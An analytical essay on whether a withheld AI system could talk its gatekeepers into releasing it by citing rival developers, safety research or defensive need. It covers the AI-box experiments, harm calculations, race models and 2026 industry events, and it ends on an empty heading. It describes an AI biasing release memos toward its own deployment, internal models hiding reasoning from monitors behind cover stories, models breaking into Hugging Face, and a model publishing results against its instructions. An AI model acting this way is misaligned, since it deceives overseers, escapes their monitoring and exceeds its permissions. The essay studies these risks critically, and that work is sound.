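# How a withheld AI could use competition between developers to argue for its release

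## Withheld AI systems, gatekeepers and competition between developers

A *withheld AI* is a trained system that its developer has decided not to release, or not to release yet. The system may only ever have been an experiment, or the developer may fear what customers would do with it or doubt that anyone can control it. The *gatekeeper* is the person or body that must approve its release, which in a company may be a chief executive, a safety committee or a board.

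A withheld system need not sit idle while people discuss it. Employees may use it every day, and one of them can ask it whether the company ought to release it, or have it write the analysis that the gatekeeper will read. Suppose the answer comes back that refusal is itself the dangerous choice. Three arguments lead there:

- The *rival argument*: if this system stays back, a competitor will release a less safe one, and the world will get the worse of the two.
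- The *research argument*: developers can make systems of this kind safe only by studying them in use, so withholding puts off the very safety it is supposed to protect.
- The *defence argument*: people who need protection, such as those who guard computer networks against intruders, go without the system's help for as long as the developer withholds it.

People make these arguments too. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, believes developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. An AI that cited competitors to argue for its release would be repeating something its gatekeeper had probably already heard from colleagues.

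### Degrees of release

All three arguments tend to treat release as a yes-or-no matter. A developer in fact has at least four options.

The first is *internal use*, in which the company runs the system itself, for research or other work. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that described an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using Model 2 and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out on its own). It had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, so developers do not always withhold a system because they fear it.

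*Restricted access* lets chosen outside users work with a system under conditions, while *general release* makes it available to the public or to any paying customer. A developer can combine the two. In September OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

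The last option is to publish the *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run a copy. The company cannot recall those copies, as it could cut off a customer or shut down a public service, and anyone who has one can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Given these options, each argument justifies less than it first seemed to. The defence argument supports restricted access for defenders. The research argument supports use, which can be internal, though whether internal use teaches enough is disputed. Only the rival argument depends heavily on general release, since a system available to a handful of testers will not draw many customers away from a competitor's.

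### Withheld systems in 2026

Until recently, most writing about gatekeepers concerned hypothetical systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. They also said the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

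The employees disagree about what to do. Some think the technical problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. One compromise would keep future frontier models (the most capable ones) for internal use instead of releasing them to the public. Another, which Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* cites from the Axios report, would offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics without giving the public the full capabilities.

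In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, to allow for more security.

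Anthropic's first point is well founded. Unreleased models carried out the 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company outside both firms, so a system can harm outsiders without being released. But a withheld AI could easily use the same point to argue for its release, saying that if keeping it inside isn't safe, there is no reason to keep it there. This argument doesn't compare the risks of internal use with those of general release, which may be greater.

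The Axios report is open to question because its sources are anonymous and it refers to "many employees" without giving a number. People who take their worries to a journalist are also probably more worried than those who do not. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Axios included no response from executives to the specific charge that they would put profits before safety. Still, the Anthropic researcher whose views Fortune reported in September had made similar complaints, saying that concern rises with seniority and that the field has no reliable way to align these systems (to give them the aims their makers intend). Evidence that strong withheld models exist also comes from named sources. Anthropic described Model 2 in its own report, and Mills recounted how one of the company's mathematicians had put forward a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a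 problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a research version of Claude that the public cannot use.

### Race dynamics

A company might consider releasing a system that its own staff think is unsafe partly because of *race dynamics*, in which a cautious developer loses ground if its competitors are not cautious.

When two developers compete, each can be careful or hurry. A developer that hurries takes the lead if the other is careful and avoids falling behind if the other hurries. Each therefore has a reason to hurry whatever the other does, so both hurry, though both would prefer that both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that falling behind does a developer serious harm and that neither developer can check or bind the other's choice. If either assumption fails, the pressure to hurry eases.

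A dispute over a military contract early in 2026 showed how quickly a rival can take a developer's place. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) argued that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. The dispute was over one customer's terms, not a withheld model, and OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

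Events in August fit the theory less well. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, without a matching promise from its closest competitor, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its preparedness framework, OpenAI's *safety policy* (a developer's published rules on which risks require which safeguards). That same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own most capable models would need no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in its report. So a company can slow down alone, at least for some weeks, though OpenAI was announcing Astra's broad release by the start of September. Because companies sometimes resist race dynamics, competition alone is not enough evidence that a rival's release is certain.

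### The AI-box experiments

The idea of a lone gatekeeper comes from a 2002 dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, and people who held that a superhuman AI would be harmless if its makers sealed it in a computer with a single text channel to the outside. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would persuade someone to let it out. When they said they could imagine nothing that would persuade them, he offered to test this by playing the AI himself.

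Yudkowsky's page on the experiment records two games, one in March 2002 against Nathan Russell and one in July against David McFadzean. If the AI was still in its box at the end, Yudkowsky would owe the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The players had agreed on only two rules, a minimum of two hours and secrecy. After the second game he wrote a fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to try again:

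- The gatekeeper has to keep talking to the AI for the agreed time, but may resist in any way, including flat refusal.
- Only a knowing, voluntary release counts. A gatekeeper whom the AI player has tricked into typing the words has not lost.
- The AI player may offer or threaten nothing in the real world.
- There is one gatekeeper, with sole power to decide, who may not consult friends or make the AI face a committee.
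- If the gatekeeper wants to test the AI or inspect its code, the AI player supplies the results.

Yudkowsky won both games. In his later essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, on the site Read the Sequences, he wrote that people then began to offer him thousands of dollars as stakes. He played three more games, won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. Justin Corwin has since played 26 games, according to the LessWrong wiki page *AI Boxing (Containment)*, and he and Yudkowsky each won many but not all of theirs. The page also lists posts by a player called Tuxedage, who announced a loss in January 2013 and then, that September, two wins followed by two more losses.

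Almost nobody knows what the players said, because Yudkowsky's protocol forbids either side to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. He imposed this rule because he expected readers of a transcript to tell themselves that they would have held out. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing what persuaded the gatekeepers, or whether the same thing could persuade someone guarding a real system.

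The games are very weak evidence of how often gatekeepers yield. Yudkowsky won three out of five, and even if those five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the standard 95% interval for his true success rate would run from about 15% to about 95%. They were far from a random sample, because he set out to play only people who both favoured boxing and said they could not imagine yielding, then relaxed the rule for the high-stakes players, who struck him as merely curious. He won both low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes games. Perhaps a gatekeeper who stands to lose thousands of dollars has a reason to refuse that no argument can overcome, but five games are too few to distinguish that from luck. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do count against the claim that people who cannot imagine being persuaded never are, since at least one such person apparently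 was.

The choice of gatekeepers has also drawn criticism. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a LessWrong essay, puts the AI player's success rate at about half and calls this suspicious, because prison guards almost never let even clever prisoners talk their way out. Its explanation is that the gatekeepers were AI safety researchers, who are used to strange scenarios and unusually willing to change their minds when they hear an argument. One commenter objected that a guard who frees a prisoner faces near-certain punishment and that most prisoners have little to offer in return. Another replied that someone who let out a real AI might also be arrested, and that the game hides this risk because the AI player writes the backstory. I think the essay's point about the choice of gatekeepers still holds, and it is awkward for AI companies, where the people who decide on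 releases are much more like the researchers than the guards.

The game also leaves out most of what surrounds a decision in a company. It has no market or competitors, so any claim about what rivals will do is fictional, whereas a real gatekeeper can look up what rivals released last month. The rules also exclude colleagues, though Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers, which he said he had no time to run. A gatekeeper in the game wins for good by holding out for two hours, but a company that refuses in August faces the question again when a competitor launches something in September, and again with its own next model.

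### Two routes to the people who decide

In Yudkowsky's AI-box game, the gatekeeper always knows who is talking. A withheld AI's argument can reach a developer just as openly, when someone asks the system about its release and it argues in favor. The listener can then discount the argument because of its source, as they would a salesman's pitch.

The other route is less visible because the AI drafts the forecasts, risk analyses and memos that people use to decide. A forecast of when a competitor will launch, or an estimate of how many attacks a defensive tool would stop, may reach the gatekeeper under an employee's name and with no recommendation attached. A consistent bias in the AI's estimates towards release would be enough to influence the decision, even if nobody argued for release and the AI had no plan. Researchers have begun to test whether models favour their own deployment.

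Direct evidence for this second route is thin. Axios listed coding, agentic work and data generation as Model 2's internal uses, which are quite different from writing release memos. A company that uses a model heavily for those tasks would plausibly also use it to prepare its decisions, but this is an inference.

A company might not catch a slanted analysis by reading the reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading "cover story". Yudkowsky's rule about tests is also less artificial than it looked. A board that relies on the withheld system's own analysis, without independent checks of the figures, is in much the same position as the gatekeeper in his game, who learns only the results that the AI player chooses to report.

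## The argument that rivals will release something less safe

The rival argument takes only a sentence to state, but it needs four separate claims to be true:

1. A rival will soon release a system of comparable ability.
2. The rival's system will be less safe than the one the developer is holding back.
3. Releasing the developer's own system would reduce the harm that the rival's system does.
4. The developer's own system is safe enough that this reduction outweighs the harm it would do itself.

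Someone who says "they will do it anyway" has made a claim only about the rival's plans. A competitor might be certain to launch next month, but with an equally safe product. Or its product might be less safe and keep doing the same damage after the developer releases its own, in which case the release adds the harm of a second system.

### Comparing the harms

A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on its other claims. Hr is the harm that the rival's system would do if released, and Ho is the harm that the developer's own system would do. The chance that the rival releases its system is q if the developer holds back and q′ if the developer goes ahead. *Displacement*, or s, is the share of the rival system's harm that releasing the developer's own system would prevent, mostly by drawing away people who would otherwise have used the rival's.

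Withholding then costs q × Hr. Releasing costs Ho + q′ × (1 − s) × Hr, which is the harm from the developer's own system plus whatever harm the rival's still does. Release is better only if:

Ho < Hr × [q − q′ × (1 − s)]

Suppose that Hr is 10, Ho is 4 and q is 0.8, so the expected harm from withholding is 8. If release leaves the rival's plans unchanged (q′ = 0.8) and prevents half of the rival's harm (s = 0.5), the expected harm from releasing is 4 + 4, and the two options tie. Now suppose that release makes the rival slightly more likely to go ahead (q′ = 0.9) and prevents only a fifth of its harm (s = 0.2). The expected harm from releasing is then 4 + 7.2, or 11.2, well above the 8 from withholding. Release would be the less harmful option only if Ho were below 0.8. Yet in both cases the rival's system is two and a half times as harmful as the developer's own, and just as likely to appear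 if the developer withholds.

If displacement is zero, even a rival who is certain to release gives the developer no reason to do the same. The right-hand side can also be negative. If the rival has a 50% chance of releasing when left alone and a 90% chance once provoked, and displacement is again a fifth, the developer should hold back even a harmless system. But the calculation can favour release. If Ho is halved to 2 in the tied case, the total harm is 6 if the developer releases and 8 if it holds back.

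The formula assumes one rival and one decision, adds the two harms as though neither system made the other more harmful, and leaves out the benefits of either. It also treats a withheld system as harmless. Internal use can hurt outsiders, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but if the company would use the system internally either way, that harm occurs with or without release and cancels out of the comparison.

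The most important omission is time. Suppose that the harms of 10 and 4 build up evenly over a year, and that the rival is six months behind. If the developer withholds its system, the rival's system has only half a year in which to do damage, so the expected harm is 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the developer releases, the expected harm is 4 from its own system plus 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2 from the rival's, or 6 in total. The two options were tied, but withholding is now clearly better, even before counting anything that people do with the six months, such as repairing vulnerable software or improving the system's safeguards. With a lag of two weeks, withholding would have almost no advantage.

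### How far behind rivals are

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Its rival OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later, on 23 April. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, reported that British government testers had found the two models comparable, and pointed out that OpenAI's was generally available.

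Those testers work for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. On a separate set of expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher average pass rate than Mythos Preview, 71.4% against 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

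By May, the AI Security Institute had received a newer version of Mythos Preview. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also finished a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally able models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, either. Still, a rival may match the model that a developer has announced while the developer already has a better one.

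Whatever the exact gap, Anthropic's decision can hardly have affected OpenAI's. Sixteen days is far too short to train a model like GPT-5.5, so OpenAI must have had it nearly ready when Anthropic made its announcement. For this pair of companies, q and q′ were both close to 1. Anyone who told Anthropic in early April that OpenAI would soon have something similar would have been right, but would still have had to show that a general release of Mythos Preview could prevent much of the harm GPT-5.5 might do.

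Developers that publish their weights are further behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 on its page *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It put the gap at 8 points on its index of general capability and compared it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag may be longer in hacking. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The institute cautioned that open models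 might not repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch's estimate for hacking, published in October, was 6 to 7 months, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

### Whether the rival is less safe

The best evidence that rivals' systems are less safe comes from these slower developers. They can't monitor or ban the people who run copies of their models, and the AI Security Institute found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models did little to hinder its tests. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that its safeguards did not block attacks or the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain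 closed models reportedly leaves out open ones.

But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. CAISI, the American partner in that assessment, had earlier judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

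OpenAI was close behind Anthropic, but it is much harder to show that OpenAI was less careful. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not reliable enough at staying within what users had authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported this decision alongside failures at both companies. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. These events do not establish which company's next model would do more harm.

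So the rival that would release soon and the rival whose system would be less safe were different companies. None of these tests found a competitor with both OpenAI's speed and Kimi K3's weaker safeguards, so they don't support a rival argument that assumes one. That could change if open-weight developers catch up, which would make the argument considerably stronger.

Developers may also judge their competitors too harshly. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) uses the term "benevolent preemption" for deploying early because you believe rivals' safety measures are worse. He attributes versions of this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but at most one of them can be running the safest company. Tan connects it to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency of groups to act too readily when any one member can act for all. If several developers each judge their own safety with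 some error, the one that overrates itself most is the most likely to decide that the world needs its system first.

### Who would switch

Displacement is the hardest quantity in the formula to estimate, and the evidence on it is indirect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that if American companies held new models back for longer, the revenue they lost would not necessarily go to Chinese developers. If customers don't switch to a Chinese model when an American company delays a release, then releasing promptly can't be preventing many of them from switching.

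The number of customers a release would draw from a rival is also only a proxy for the harm it would prevent. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for a system that doesn't refuse, and will have no reason to leave it when a safer one appears. For deliberate misuse, the claim that a rival's system is less safe therefore counts against the claim that releasing a safer one would reduce the harm, because the weaker the rival's safeguards, the more its dangerous users will prefer to stay. Open weights make this worse, since people who have already downloaded a model can keep it whatever anyone else releases.

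The rival argument is strongest when the harm is accidental, the rival is a close commercial competitor, and the withheld system really is the safer of the two. For example, a company's AI agent might delete its records or enter someone else's network by mistake. The harm from such accidents depends largely on how many ordinary businesses use the system, and most of them would be glad to have a safer one. A developer that won half of its rival's customers might prevent something like half of these accidents.

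### How a release can speed up rivals

A release may also help the competitor catch up. Chinese developers can train on the answers of American models, a practice known as *distillation*, and copy methods that an American company has already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind American developers with this help and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have no new ones to learn from for roughly that long, so the gap might not change much.

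These are rough estimates, and some of the help, such as leaked ideas and stolen secrets, doesn't depend on release. But they suggest that the developer partly controls the rival's schedule. In the earlier example, with a rival six months behind, releasing did 6 units of harm and withholding did 4. If release also sped the rival up by three months, releasing would do 7.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a different effect of competition, the pressure to cut precautions. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its level of precaution. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with a probability equal to its level of precaution. Otherwise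 there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its precautions slightly has a better chance of winning, and this gain is worth more when enmity is high and when capability varies little between teams. But trimming also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, and each of n equal teams wins one time in n. Teams stop trimming when the expected gain equals the expected harm, which is when precautions equal the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and n. More teams therefore mean fewer precautions, because each team expects to win less often, and so expects its own carelessness to cause a disaster less often.

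With enmity and maximum capability both set at 1, the chance of disaster when teams know nothing about each other's capability or their own is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If every team knows every team's capability, the chance rises to 67% and 83%, because a leader who can see a competitor just behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. With two teams, halving enmity lowers the risk from 50% to zero without this knowledge, and from 67% to about 42% with it.

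In this model, accurate news that a competitor is close can make a developer less careful. When the teams know nothing, they all take the same precautions, so a team would be wrong to call its rivals less safe than itself, even though it would be right that they were cutting corners. However, the model has only one race and one winner, and the winner cannot build its AI and then withhold it.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms that improve their systems over time, where whichever releases first takes more than half of the market. Waiting makes a product better and safer, but each firm fears that the other will release first. Both therefore release earlier than would be best for society, and the larger the first firm's share, the earlier they release. To illustrate with Qi's example, if a year's work closes 63% of the distance to a perfect system and a firm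 discounts future profits by about 10% a year, a firm with no competitor would wait about 2.4 years. With a competitor, it would wait less than nine months if the first to release takes 60% of the market, and less than five months if the first takes 70%.

In this model, the later release is always safer, so a developer that rushes to release before a less safe rival ends up releasing the less safe product itself. The second firm still releases, so going first does not delay its rival. But Qi assumes that more development always makes a system less harmful, whereas a more developed AI may be more dangerous. Qi describes the paper as preliminary, and it has not been peer reviewed.

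Tan uses a similar race to explain why fear of catastrophe might not slow anyone down. If a disaster would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it, each one faces the same loss whether it hurries or waits, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. Qi quotes a similar remark from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept advancing. Both conclusions assume that one developer holding back doesn't change the chance of disaster. If holding back slows rivals or takes one dangerous system off the market, the chance falls, and restraint has some value.

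### Mistaken beliefs about rivals

A gatekeeper can look up what a competitor has released but not what it is about to release. Governments have made expensive mistakes when guessing what a rival was about to do. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American officials and politicians believed that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Some intelligence analysts forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the following years.

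The forecasters had relied heavily on estimates of what the Soviet Union could build because they knew little about its actual production. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged them by boasting about his missile production. AI companies have similar reasons to exaggerate, since a company can attract investors and staff more easily if it seems about to launch something remarkable. A forecast that a competitor will release within weeks may be based on little more than the competitor's publicity.

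Karl Mueller argues more generally that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology, so a false belief that the rival is close to a breakthrough can set off a conflict. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on competition between states. His argument need not contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because the teams in their safest case are aware of their ignorance, unlike the Americans who feared the missile gap and thought they knew.

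By contrast, the claim that OpenAI would soon match Mythos Preview would have passed any check within three weeks. The missile gap gives the gatekeeper reason to ask what evidence a forecast about a rival rests on, and whether anyone outside the rival company has seen that evidence, but not to assume that the forecast is false.

### The dispute over racing in 2026

Many of the people who warn about competition have China in mind. In September, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, President Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. David Sacks,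 a venture capitalist who formerly advised Trump on AI, has said that an America that lost the race to China would no longer be the world's leading country, according to Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*.

Some evidence supports this argument. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", and that other senior figures there also rejected the calls to slow down. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company's slower pace had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a Nikkei count showing that ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September alone.

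Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, makes a more unusual argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is when states are unsure how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race could be safer by shortening it. Miles Brundage replies in his chapter that fierce competition is already leading companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will grow as the systems become more capable.

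Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, often appears alongside Sacks as an opponent of slowing down, but for different reasons. He dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives" in an interview with CBS News, and Woodhouse quotes him from 2025 doubting that it matters who wins the race. Someone who holds that view can favour release because he thinks the systems are safe, but could hardly favour it because a rival would otherwise win.

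Bessent and Sacks's case is also about a country's lead in technology, not the sale of a particular system. A country could keep its lead with models that its companies and government used internally. General release might even shrink the lead, if ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese developers learn from American products. To support release, the argument about China would need a further step, such as showing that American companies can't pay for the next model without selling this one.

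In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, rejected the idea of "racing forward at all costs" as absurd given the stakes. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reported. He added in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he thought broader measures were also necessary. He was writing about training larger systems, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. Pachocki can accept that rivals will press ahead, because if a company's own system might escape control, Ho may be so large that no plausible displacement could make up for it.

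### If I don't, someone else will

Philosophers debated this kind of excuse long before AI companies existed. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Anyone who judges acts only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this neglected George's commitments and his responsibility for his own actions.

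Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He had more sympathy than Williams with judging acts by their results and did not dismiss the excuse outright, but he showed how easily it goes wrong. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The bandits then have qualms, so the next time each of them takes one bean from every villager. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a very small harm to each of many people still counts, and should count as a fraction of the whole. An AI release that slightly raises everyone's risk of fraud or attack is a harm of this kind.

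In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit dealt with cases that the beans example does not settle, where a replacement really would do all of the damage. In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so if people are responsible only for the difference they make on their own, neither has harmed him. Parfit's answer was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes nothing worse by itself.

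Two developers that each release a dangerous system because the other is about to do so are in much the same position as the two gunmen. Each may be right about the other, but together they still cause all of the harm. Parfit's answer defeats the excuse that one more release makes no difference. It doesn't rule out a release that would leave people better off than holding back would, but the developer has to show that its system would prevent more harm than it caused, which no fact about the rival's plans can establish.

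## The argument that safety research needs the system in use

One way to show that a release would prevent more harm than it caused is to point to what people would learn from it. The research argument takes this approach, but it runs together three claims:

- Safety researchers need access to the most capable systems.
- Some failures appear only when many real people use a system.
- The system could do safety research itself.

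Only the claim about many users supports general release, because researchers can study a system, and a system can do research, without public access.

### How the idea became company doctrine

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared malicious use. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, the company called this "outsized caution". It wrote that such caution made sense if powerful AI was going to arrive in one sudden jump, because developers could then do little except rehearse for it. By then OpenAI expected a long series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It uses the term *iterative deployment* for releasing systems in steps, watching what happens and applying the lessons. It also argues that this practice gives society time to adapt and brings people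 the benefits sooner.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputed this history. Fortune (2025) reported his reply that the GPT-2 launch was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. If he is right, the doctrine has always allowed a developer to withhold its strongest version while people study a weaker one. OpenAI also wrote in its own statement that if a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test the model in controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

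Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems. This argument supports building a powerful model but not selling it. According to the essay, Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research first. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

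Both companies now also use models that they have not released, such as Anthropic's Model 2. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that its recent, limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Employees saw the model do things that the company's tests had not caught. For example, it once published its results on a public site after OpenAI had told it to share them only inside the company.

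OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The replays were a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. Still, the company found a problem in use, fixed at least part of it and checked the fix without releasing the model.

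### What many users can reveal

Part of the case for general release is that rare failures are more likely to appear in wide use than in testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. The chance of seeing this at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ. Ten thousand test conversations would give a chance of about 1%, and a 95% chance would take about three million. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At one conversation each per week, they would have encountered about 500 cases a week.

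But a developer could collect three million conversations without releasing the system to the public. Five thousand testers who each held 20 conversations a day would reach that number in a month, and they could also look for failures deliberately. Testers would provide less variety, because people who are chosen by a company and know they are testing will include few who turn to a chatbot in a crisis and probably nobody who is planning a fraud.

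The best-known failure to surface after a launch involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

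OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Nothing in the launch process measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users and launched, which it later called "the wrong call". The sycophancy probably came partly from a training change that began rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one.

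This supports the research argument up to a point, since a few days of general use exposed a problem that the whole review process had let through. OpenAI concluded that tests will never catch everything and that real use helps it to spot subtle problems. But sycophancy was a foreseeable failure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models had a section against it. OpenAI could therefore have written a test for it earlier, and has since done so.

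The small trial is a bigger problem for the argument, because people were actually using the system and the results were still misleading. OpenAI was measuring whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people. A larger trial with the same measurements would have given the same wrong result with more confidence. Among other remedies, OpenAI proposed an extra testing phase before some launches for users who volunteer to give feedback, which is closer to restricted access than to general release.

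OpenAI's point about giving society time to adapt is harder to answer with better testing. If a developer withholds several generations of a system and then releases the latest, the public has to cope with all the changes at once. This is a good reason not to let the gap between internal and public systems grow indefinitely. But a developer can narrow the gap by first releasing a weaker model or a limited product, rather than the system it is most worried about.

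### Models that can tell a test from real use

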